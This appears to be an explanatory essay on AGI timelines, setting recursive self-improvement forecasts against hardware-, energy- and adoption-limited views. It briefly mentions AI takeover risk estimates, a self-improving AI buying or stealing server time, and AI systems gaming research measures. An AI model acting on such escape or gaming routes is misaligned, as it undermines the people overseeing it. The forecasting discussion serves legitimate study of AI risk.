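# Short AGI timelines and infrastructure-centred views: how beliefs about recursive self-improvement shape reactions to arguments about AI hardware

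## What drives AI progress, and what recursive self-improvement would change

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a particular capability, usually given as a median date or a probability by a given year. The capability is most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Many people with short timelines, of a few years or less, expect AI to take over AI research and then do it better or faster with each round, a process they call recursive self-improvement. Others take an infrastructure-centred view and expect progress to take decades, at a pace set by chips, electricity and slow adoption. The two groups often agree about the hardware but draw opposite conclusions from it.

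In the October 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, listed an inability to secure more computing power as a major risk to its business, as Nusca (2026) reported in *Will compute curtail the personal AI agent push?* This can be read as a sign that hardware will limit AI progress. The news site Tom's Hardware had made a similar argument in June, after Anthropic published an essay about AI that builds its own successor, pointing out that developers with such plans still have to reckon with compute. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) seems to treat the prospectus more as a reason to hurry. On his reading, the company's core plan is to "close the loop" on self-improvement, it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails, and it will need more than the roughly $800 billion of computing it has already committed to.

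Chip shortages come and go, so any claim of one needs a date. By 30 November, Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, was describing Anthropic handing chips back and SpaceX cutting its rents. But the disagreement is about what chips do for AI research, not the state of the rental market in any one month.

### The inputs, and the three uses of compute

Building a better AI model takes chips, electricity to run them, algorithms (the methods for building and training the model), training data and researchers' labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how these inputs connect. Computing power, data and efficient algorithms together produce a model's capabilities. To improve the algorithms, researchers need experiments and, increasingly, help from AI models. This creates a feedback loop in which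 a more capable model helps people find better algorithms, which make the next model more capable.

Compute is the amount of calculation that chips can perform, and a lab uses it in three ways. Training compute goes into the run that produces a model. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas, often at smaller scale, before the lab commits to that run. Inference compute runs the finished models, for customers or for the lab's own staff. An AI agent that does research needs inference compute to run and experiment compute to test its ideas. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much inference compute labs already devote to research.

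Training and serving customers compete for the same machines. Anthropic has capped customers' usage at peak hours and schedules its training around those hours, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's compute spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million for all of 2023.

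Within research and development, the run that produces the famous model is a small item. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and only about a tenth of it on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that never came out. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they put the share of final runs at 12% and 23%. These are shares of money. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than a big training run does, so their share of the actual calculation is probably lower. (Denain and Wu count the final runs as part of "R&D compute"; some other writers use that phrase for experiment compute alone.)

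### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a developer get more out of the same chips. Researchers combine compute and algorithmic progress in a single measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms.

Suppose a lab trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it has 300 units, and its researchers have found methods that reach any given level of ability with a third of the compute. Matching the new run with the old methods would take 900 units, nine times the compute of the first run. After a second year of the same gains, the factor would be 81.

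If hardware stays fixed at 100 units and algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute triples in the first year and reaches nine times its starting level after two. To match the earlier pace, researchers would have to make the algorithms nine times better every year. In a software intelligence explosion, the algorithms would improve even faster than that, because AI-made software improvements would accelerate AI progress while hardware stayed fixed.

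Threefold a year is a fair round estimate of algorithmic progress, but nobody knows the rate well. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of 3 times a year for pretraining (the long first phase of training) and of 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole training process. Over three years, the last two rates compound to factors of about 40 and 1,000. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

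Multiplying hardware gains by software gains also assumes that the two are independent, and they may not be. One cited estimate is that algorithms improve by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for frontier models. If some methods pay off only in large runs, a lab with a fixed amount of hardware might lose part of its algorithmic progress too.

### From Good's machine to recursive self-improvement

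The idea that AI could drive its own progress is older than the AI industry. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, sketched it in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He suggested first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, one could probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for slightly more money, that of a baby Newton. People would then explain to the machine how its own parts fit together and set it to work on a successor that would be bigger and "far more economical". Good guessed that this would happen by 1978. He accompanied this timeline with a very large hardware cost estimate, based on the number of neurons in the human cortex, but wondered whether it was too high because electronic parts would run about a million times faster than neurons.

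The famous version of this argument dates from 1965, when I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In the passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good also said it was more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. People now usually call that kind of AI superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

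The weak step in this argument is "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better one, we don't know how much better it will be, or how hard the next improvement will be. Yudkowsky (2013) made this the central question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it is the number of new neutrons each neutron leads to in a uranium pile, and used it for the amount of further improvement each unit of improvement leads to. If k is one half, the gains are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, and their sum never passes 2. Yudkowsky called this a fizzle. If k is slightly above one, growth continues at something like the pace of an economy, and people have some chance to react. If k is far above one, the explosion happens. In that scenario, an AI improves itself "without the need to build new chip factories first", though Yudkowsky also included the possibility of it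 buying or stealing time on existing servers.

Yudkowsky's writings of the 2000s popularised the term recursive self-improvement, which people now use in at least three ways. According to notes by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, some people apply the term to any feedback from AI models into better AI models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others for AI that improves itself with no people involved. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used the term for AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research. The following month, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and added the condition "given enough compute".

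It helps to keep the three apart.

AI assists research when people still do the work but get more of it done. The usual measure is labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the useful work of human researchers.

AI has automated research once the research can proceed without people. The AI Futures Project, which publishes dated forecasts, calls a milestone of this kind the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). SAR is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

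Acceleration means that progress is getting faster, whoever does the work. Cunningham and colleagues call it self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Suppose algorithms take a year to become three times more efficient. If the next tripling takes eight months and the one after that takes five, progress is accelerating. If the next takes eighteen months, progress is slowing, even if no human has touched the code.

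A lab could therefore automate all its research and see no explosion, a point Cunningham and colleagues make directly against Good. Ideas may get harder to find, or the AI researchers may run short of something they can't replace, such as experiments. Economists describe that second possibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily one input can stand in for another. A lab with few chips and a million AI researchers can make do with cleverer, smaller experiments if the elasticity is high, but if it is low, the researchers have to wait for chips. Acceleration could also come before full automation. In the future Anthropic thinks most likely on present evidence, people still choose the research directions while efficiency gains compound.

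Some writers doubt that the loop closes at all. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what "self" refers to. He argues that the recent gains are largest on tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, and that they do not show that AI can choose a research question or see that an approach has failed. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff.

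### Three claims about hardware

"Hardware matters" can mean several different things, and much of the argument about chips goes wrong because people run them together.

One claim about hardware is that chips, memory or power limit how fast or how far AI can progress. Anthropic writes that chip fabrication or grid expansion may turn out to be the constraint, though it considers a stall unlikely. A second claim is that whoever holds more chips gains a decisive lead in capability. A third is that lasting success in AI comes from supplying and spreading the infrastructure, and much less from having the best model first.

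Someone who expects a software intelligence explosion has to reject the first claim, at least for the period that matters, because they expect progress to accelerate on existing chips. But they have good reason to accept the second. If two labs have equally good AI researchers and one has ten times the chips, that lab can run far more copies of those researchers and far more experiments. Anthropic writes that once AI builds its own successors, the pace depends entirely on the availability of compute or on how fast the AI finds new efficiencies. Progress may then be very fast, but compute still governs its speed, and a rival with fewer chips falls behind.

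Conversely, a person who thinks power supply and adoption will make progress take decades for everyone accepts the limit but may see little value in the advantage, because a year's lead in models matters little in a thirty-year contest. The industry claim then looks natural. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) gives a version of it when summarising the case for selling American chips to China: if AI is a technology like electricity or cars, the race is about infrastructure and adoption. Its summary of the opposing case compares advanced chips to enriched uranium.

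There is another reason to doubt the advantage besides timelines. If most research spending goes on finding out what works, as Denain and Wu's figures suggest, a competitor who learns what works could repeat the result for a fraction of the cost. That competitor should need fewer experiments and put a larger share of its compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

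The positions part on these questions:

- Can AI researchers speed up AI research when experiment compute grows slowly or not at all?
- Does each gain in software make the next one easier to find, or harder?
- How much of the speed-up that outsiders have now measured inside Anthropic comes from AI labour, and how much from additional chips?
- How many chips, power plants and data centres can anyone build before the dates in the short forecasts?
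- If AI does become superhuman at AI research, how soon does the rest of the economy feel it?
- Does a person's timeline predict which of the three hardware claims that person accepts?

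## The case that AI research will soon speed itself up

People with short timelines usually argue that AI will take over AI research in steps, starting with the coding at an AI lab. It then becomes good enough to decide which experiments are worth running, and soon after that it can do the research without people. Each step brings the next one closer because the people or AIs working on it have better tools than before. By the end, the lab makes years of progress in months with chips it already owns.

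The AI Futures Project has given these steps names and dates. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The third is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project defines AGI as TED-AI, which is a strict definition because it compares AI with the best people in each field.

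### From coding to research

An AI that coded perfectly would still not automate research, because someone would have to choose which experiments to run. Forecasters call this judgement "research taste", and it matters more when compute is scarce and a lab can test only a few of its ideas. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, pointed to early results from P-Zero Research on this skill. According to the project, Claude Opus 5 was about level with human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

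A simple calculation shows why people expect the speed-up to come late and then all at once. Suppose AI does half of a lab's research work instantly, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the work, research goes ten times as fast, and at 99% it goes a hundred times as fast. (This leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments to run.) Sceptics can use the same calculation, because if people still have to do 10% of the work, the lab can't go more than ten times as fast. Halstead suggested that the remaining work might be the kind that needs sound judgement about what is true, or a reliable habit of doing what people meant, since AI systems may gain these more slowly than technical skill.

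The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI now excels at. AI systems have produced hundreds of new mathematical results by being very persistent and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, but they have shown much less ability to ask deep new questions. That is a serious gap in mathematics, because mathematicians mostly want understanding. It matters less to AI labs, which mostly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or the model smarter, and can test this directly. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers had most of the ingredients before 2017, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have combined them two years earlier.

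One critic, Cindy Wu, replied that the hard part is defining the measure, and that most of the work is done once a lab has a number that tracks general intelligence and that an AI can't game. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that such numbers exist. The main one is how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. Others are how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. I think the first is a strong answer for pretraining, where labs already optimise that number directly. Someone could run the other tests, but it is less clear that an AI could improve on them for long without learning to game them.

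Data is the other common worry. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project said in August that including it properly would probably lengthen his forecast a bit. Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. This finding is still compatible with short timelines, because the data improved mostly through better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic data, which is work that machine-learning researchers do and that AI could take over.

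### How the forecasts moved

In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told this story as a month-by-month scenario. Lifland, one of the authors, said in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety, that they wrote it because plenty of people talked about an AI takeover but few had worked through what it would look like. The fictional company in the scenario, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, so as to beat both China and its American rivals. It is also building data centres that can train a model with a thousand times the compute of GPT-4, so the scenario's intelligence explosion takes place on a very large amount of hardware. Full automation of coding leads to superintelligence within 2027.

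The authors' modal year, the single most likely one, was 2027, though many readers took it as a firm prediction. The authors' medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, was 2030.

The forecasts then moved later. When the project published a new forecasting model in December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Their medians have moved earlier at every update since.

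| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | – | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | – | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |

*Median dates for the Automated Coder.*

The April change came mostly from coding agents. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relied on METR's time horizons, which measure a model's ability by how long the coding tasks it can finish take a person. Kokotajlo had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months and now thought it was doubling every four. He had also expected an Automated Coder to need an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years, but he cut that to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6.

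The authors were never very happy with this method, because nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to replacing all the engineers, or whether any finite one does. By August they preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple version of the calculation. It subtracts one from the uplift, so that no help counts as zero, and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so AI would reach the Automated Coder level in May 2028.

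The current uplift is the least certain of these numbers. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in an internal survey. With the other two numbers unchanged, starting from 4 brings the Automated Coder forward to about September 2027, and starting from 1.2 pushes it back to about May 2029. The gap is only about 20 months because the date depends mostly on the assumption of steady doubling.

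Two other methods, based on time horizons and on the leading company's revenue, gave similar dates. The authors found this somewhat reassuring, but noted that they may have favoured parameters that confirmed their existing beliefs. They were still very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

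They had also been comparing the world with their own scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities were progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August their estimate was 70 to 90%. So in the summer of 2026 they thought AI 2027 was roughly right, but that events were running behind its schedule.

### The November 2026 update

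On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted these estimates into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. The AI 2027 scenario reaches that level about five months later, so by this measure AI progress had moved from behind the scenario to ahead of it.

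Because labour is only one input to research, AI has to make employees considerably more than 1.7 times as productive to speed up overall progress 1.7-fold.

In August, Kokotajlo was the most bullish of the group, with a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. Now all the authors think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 between 35% and 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. The METR report was the largest single reason for the change, but the authors also tried several ways of estimating the date.

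| Method | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's R&D tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the rising speed-up from each added point of model capability | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software intelligence explosion | some time in 2027 |
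| The project's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first method gives July or September, depending on whether one allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The fourth gives December if the staff's reports of uplift are accurate, and July if there was no meaningful automation a year ago and all of the speed-up is recent. Davidson's model yields superintelligence in about a year, but only if a software intelligence explosion happens, which the sceptics doubt. The full model gives the earliest dates because it includes the feedback from automation, but those dates move later if one also requires the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May 2026.

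I don't think the six methods, most of which give dates in 2027, should count as six independent pieces of evidence. Most of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself, so an error in either would shift several dates together. However, most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which should make their dates too late.

The update is also an admission that the project's model had failed. Less than three months earlier, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, it had given a speed-up this large by November a chance of under 4%. The authors tried changing the model's parameters and structure to see what would have predicted it, and came to no strong conclusions. But two of their findings suggest that the model underestimated how much a given improvement in AI would help with research. In the typical run that matches METR's estimate, AI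 already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The authors also infer that each added point of capability must recently have multiplied the speed-up by more than before.

Others have drawn similar conclusions from METR's report. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervenes. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. He defines it as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is close to TED-AI.

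### Christiano and the labs

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback. He later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and he recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In an interview for Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), published on 16 November, he gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development does not slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and said it would be significantly above 10% if developers went as fast as they could. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he put the risk over three years near 50% if the labs take no proactive steps. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

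His reasoning follows the same chain. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* as saying that his main short-term worry is the automation of AI development, followed by "rapid increases in the quality and quantity of labor applied to AI R&D". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he had changed his view because of METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

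Christiano asks the labs to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he thinks would take months, possibly six to twelve. Otherwise, an adversary could steal a lab's methods and race ahead if the lab later slowed down for safety. His worry is about software, because the ideas that make a data centre productive might fit in a few files and so be much easier to steal than the data centre itself.

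The labs' own statements also support this case. In September Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. Two more doublings would take the figure past 100%, but there is no reason to expect the remaining tasks to be as easy to hand over as the first quarter. OpenAI reported that the tenth of its researchers who use AI most heavily each went from about $1,000 of internal coding agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Spending doesn't measure progress, but it does show that AI labour uses a lot of chips. At $7,000 a day, one such researcher would use $1.75 million of computing in 250 working days.

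Anthropic has also officially predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to make this prediction precise enough to test and judged it unlikely to come true.

AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate how fast AI is improving, but their record is better than that incentive would suggest. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters (people with the best records in predicting geopolitics) were among the least accurate. AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to eighteen would have done pretty well. This record is a reason to take the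 companies' reports seriously, but it is weaker support for their forecasts of full automation, which is a much larger step than anything in those 18 months.

### A milder version

One can accept nearly all of this and still think 2027 is too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028 and nobody had tried to slow down. He thinks the AI Futures Project and others moved in the right direction, but that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He uses "superintelligence" loosely enough to cover SAR as well as TED-AI.

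He also finds it odd that one report changed so many people's minds. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months, and he thinks much of the change should have happened then. This would explain why his own numbers are less dramatic.

When growth is accelerating, a small change in the rate of acceleration can greatly change when the crucial events happen, so Mowshowitz wants plans that can work by 2027 but include a fallback if those events come later. He therefore has to consider a power plant that opens in 2029, which someone confident about 2027 could almost ignore.

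### How this view answers a hardware objection

Suppose someone objects that the grid can't supply enough electricity for the data centres that AI companies want in 2030. A person who expects SAR in 2027 will first ask whether the shortage arrives before AI has automated research. If it doesn't, the shortage affects how widely the world can use superhuman AI, and perhaps who can use it, but comes too late to prevent superhuman AI from being developed.

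If hardware does constrain progress earlier, better software might ease the constraint. A shortage of memory chips matters less if researchers find methods that need less memory, and better algorithms would likewise ease a shortage of training compute. On this view, a hardware limit estimated at today's level of efficiency is a poor guide to the limit after a year of automated research.

A post about *AI 2027* on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, attributes about half of the scaling of AI since 2020 to better algorithms. If compute stopped growing and algorithms improved ten times as fast, AI as a whole would therefore improve five times as fast. For example, if a lab's compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, its effective compute grows ninefold a year. If its compute then stopped growing but it made ten years of algorithmic progress in one, its efficiency would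 triple ten times, multiplying its effective compute by about 59,000. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken five years.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the tenfold speed-up. If AI researchers can work that fast, hardware doesn't need to grow, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether they can do so when the number of experiments they can run is fixed. Scarce compute for experiments is therefore the hardware objection that is hardest for this view to answer. The scarcity would limit research from the first day, and the only answer is that better researchers will learn more from each experiment.

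Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks he and Kokotajlo differ most on how likely a software intelligence explosion is. In their November discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he describes one that runs for many orders of magnitude before fizzling out, with perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He gives this a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years, and says Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%.

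The forecasters at the AI Futures Project take hardware into account. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in training compute to hold progress back, before counting any help from automated research. In August, the forecasters changed their forecasting model to reflect that a lab has to train a new AI model before it can benefit from most software improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. But they also expect AI to work on hardware. Their forecasting model omits this, so Lifland shortened his forecast of the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence to allow for automated chip research and production. Halstead thought that including automated hardware research would make it quite unlikely that getting from the Automated Coder to TED-AI would take five years or more.

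## The case that hardware, energy and adoption set the pace

Two groups doubt the short forecasts for physical or economic reasons, but they disagree about chips. Tim Dettmers, who researches efficient AI at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks that chips have almost stopped improving and that AI progress will soon stall with them. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, thinks that chips will keep improving quickly, and he sees hardware mainly as an industry to build.

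### Dettmers's argument that chips have peaked

Dettmers published *Why AGI Will Not Happen* in December 2025. He contributed some of the gains he thinks are now ending. Much of his earlier work was on storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, and he says Nvidia's Blackwell chips implement his findings in hardware.

Dettmers starts from the point that computation is physical. A chip has to move data to where the calculation happens and then do the calculation. Smaller transistors have greatly reduced the resources needed for the calculation. They have helped much less with moving data because, by his account, the resources needed to move it rise with the square of the distance. A processor's caches (its small stores of nearby memory) show the effect. The L1, L2 and L3 caches all use the same technology, but L2 and L3 are slower because they are bigger and so lie further from the core. Memory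 now takes up almost all the area of a chip. Dettmers says an engineer could easily fit 10 exaflops, or ten billion billion calculations a second, on a single chip, but the memory couldn't supply data fast enough to use them.

He then argues that performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, he says, chip designers have relied on features they can add only once, such as special units for multiplying matrices, faster memory and lower precision. Halving the number of bits in each number halves the data to be moved, and designers have gone from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. Two more halvings would reach a single bit, but Dettmers thinks that 4 bits is already about the end, and that any further change will save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. He thinks the remaining gains will come from connecting the chips in a rack or data centre more efficiently, and he expects those gains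 to run out in 2026 or 2027.

This matters because, according to Dettmers, steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. Suppose each step up in ability takes ten times as much computation as the last. If chips also become ten times cheaper to use between steps, every step costs the same, say $1 billion. If chips stop improving, the next three steps cost $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion. The last figure is more than Anthropic's total computing commitments by the autumn of 2026. Dettmers therefore thought in December 2025 that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left".

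He does not expect better algorithms to help much. The transformer combines the simplest ways to process local information and to pool information from further away, and he considers it "close to physically optimal". New ideas in a mature field also tend to resemble the old ones, so each adds less. (The writer Ramez Naam has modelled self-improvement with similar diminishing returns.)

Dettmers denies that recursive self-improvement could run away, because a superintelligence would need exponentially more resources to keep improving itself. He argues that it would find little left to improve in chips or the transformer, and that it could not speed up the development, manufacture and testing of faster memory. He expects it to fill gaps in what AI can do without advancing the frontier.

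Part of the disagreement is about the definition of AGI. Dettmers says true AGI must also do physical work, and he doubts robots will learn it cheaply, because data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. Someone could accept his claims about robots and still expect AI to automate AI research, which takes place on computers.

The essay also contains a tension. Dettmers warns the frontier labs that software could destroy the value of their data centres. Small Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai get close to the frontier with few chips, and he thinks better software could let anyone run a 300-billion-parameter model as efficiently as OpenAI runs its own. But if software can replace that much hardware, automated researchers would have plenty left to discover. He might answer that these companies are mostly catching up, which is easier than leading, so their success is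 weaker evidence about whether the leaders' chips are worth having.

His own work in January 2026 is ambiguous in the same way. His small team used 32 GPUs, and later 96, to train a coding agent that could match a much larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, on a particular private codebase. The agent learned from the larger model's output, so someone else had to train that model first.

Dettmers's comparison with biology is weaker still. He argues that human brains stopped growing because a pregnant woman could not get enough energy from food to support bigger brains in both herself and her baby, and that digital computers are close to a similar limit. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that physics allows far more intelligence per watt than today's computers provide, even if nobody knows how to build such a machine. Data centres can also draw millions of times more power than a brain.

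### Fu's reply

Dan Fu works on the same kind of problem as Dettmers but drew the opposite conclusion. He is a professor at the University of California San Diego and leads the team at Together AI that writes kernels, the low-level programs that control how a GPU carries out each calculation. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his reply to Dettmers, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*.

Fu pointed out that AI developers use their chips inefficiently. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often used only about 20% of their chips' theoretical computing capacity. For inference, when chips run finished models, the figure is often below 10%. Full use would therefore get five times as much training and more than ten times as much inference from the same chips. Nobody will reach 100%, but a lab that went from 20% to 40% would effectively double its training cluster without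 buying anything.

Dettmers could accept these numbers, because chips often sit idle while waiting for data, which is the problem he describes. Fu thinks programmers can remove much of that waiting. But the possible gain is limited, and a fivefold gain equals about eighteen months of algorithmic progress at threefold a year, so better use of chips can only delay the hardware limit Dettmers describes.

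Fu also argued that models lag behind hardware. Developers had trained the models of late 2025 on older chips, and clusters with more than 100,000 chips of the newest generation had barely come into use. It was therefore too early to judge the value of new hardware by the models of the day.

Turck (2026) interviewed Dettmers and Fu together in *The End of GPU Scaling*, and they agreed on more than the titles of their essays suggest. Both thought AI's impact would come from useful products and wide adoption, and both were enthusiastic about agents. Dettmers had written that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, and he later disclosed that an AI model had written over 95% of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation. Fu said agents had become good enough to help write GPU kernels, which he considered one of the hardest tests of a programmer.

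If AI can write kernels, it can recover some of the wasted computation. That would speed up AI research on chips a lab already owns, the kind of gain a software intelligence explosion needs. Fu was arguing only that hardware has not reached its limit, but his example also supports the case for short timelines.

### Which of Dettmers's dates have passed

Dettmers's claim that performance per dollar peaked in 2018 was testable as soon as he made it. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark, *InferenceX v2*, on nearly 1,000 GPUs. It measures how well different chips serve AI models, which produce text in small pieces called tokens. According to a summary on the forum SemiWiki, Nvidia's Blackwell racks produced 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper, the previous generation, depending on how fast each user needs a reply.

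Taken literally, Dettmers's claim is wrong for serving large models. But he can say that the gain came from the features on his list, since the Blackwell racks in this test used 4-bit numbers and connected 72 GPUs so closely that they could work almost as one. The benchmark does not show that Nvidia can find another improvement of that size. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, will be a better test, and Dettmers's date for the end of rack-level gains allows until the end of 2027 to see the result.

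Training has also become faster, though the evidence comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips. It reports that its GB300 racks pretrained DeepSeek-V3 at a record 1,648 trillion calculations a second per GPU. That is nearly five times the roughly 340 trillion implied by DeepSeek's published figures for its original run (37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and about 2.7 million GPU hours). The gain comes partly from a faster chip and partly from better use of it. The newer chip also costs more, so performance per dollar rose less.

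Fu's prediction about large clusters has come true. In September 2026, Huang announced that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs, according to Duprey's *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (2026). That spring, he had said that the models then in use were largely trained on Hopper.

Dettmers's "one year" of scaling ended in December 2026 without a plateau, and the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with one. The speed-up does not fully refute him, because METR attributed most of it to AI's help with research rather than to bigger training runs. It is stronger evidence against his claim that self-improvement brings only small gains than against his claim about chips. The "two years" version of his forecast runs until December 2027.

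In January he also said he would not be surprised if academic labs matched frontier coding agents on private code by the end of 2026. Outsiders can't easily check that, since the code is private.

### Huang and the business of turning electrons into tokens

Huang agrees with Dettmers that shrinking transistors no longer improves chips much on its own. In an interview for Patel's *Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that Moore's law, the improvement in chips from smaller transistors, now gives about 25% a year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes about ten years. But he said Nvidia had made Blackwell 30 to 50 times as efficient as Hopper by redesigning the chips, network, software and algorithms together. He expects Nvidia to keep finding such gains, whereas Dettmers thinks they are nearly exhausted.

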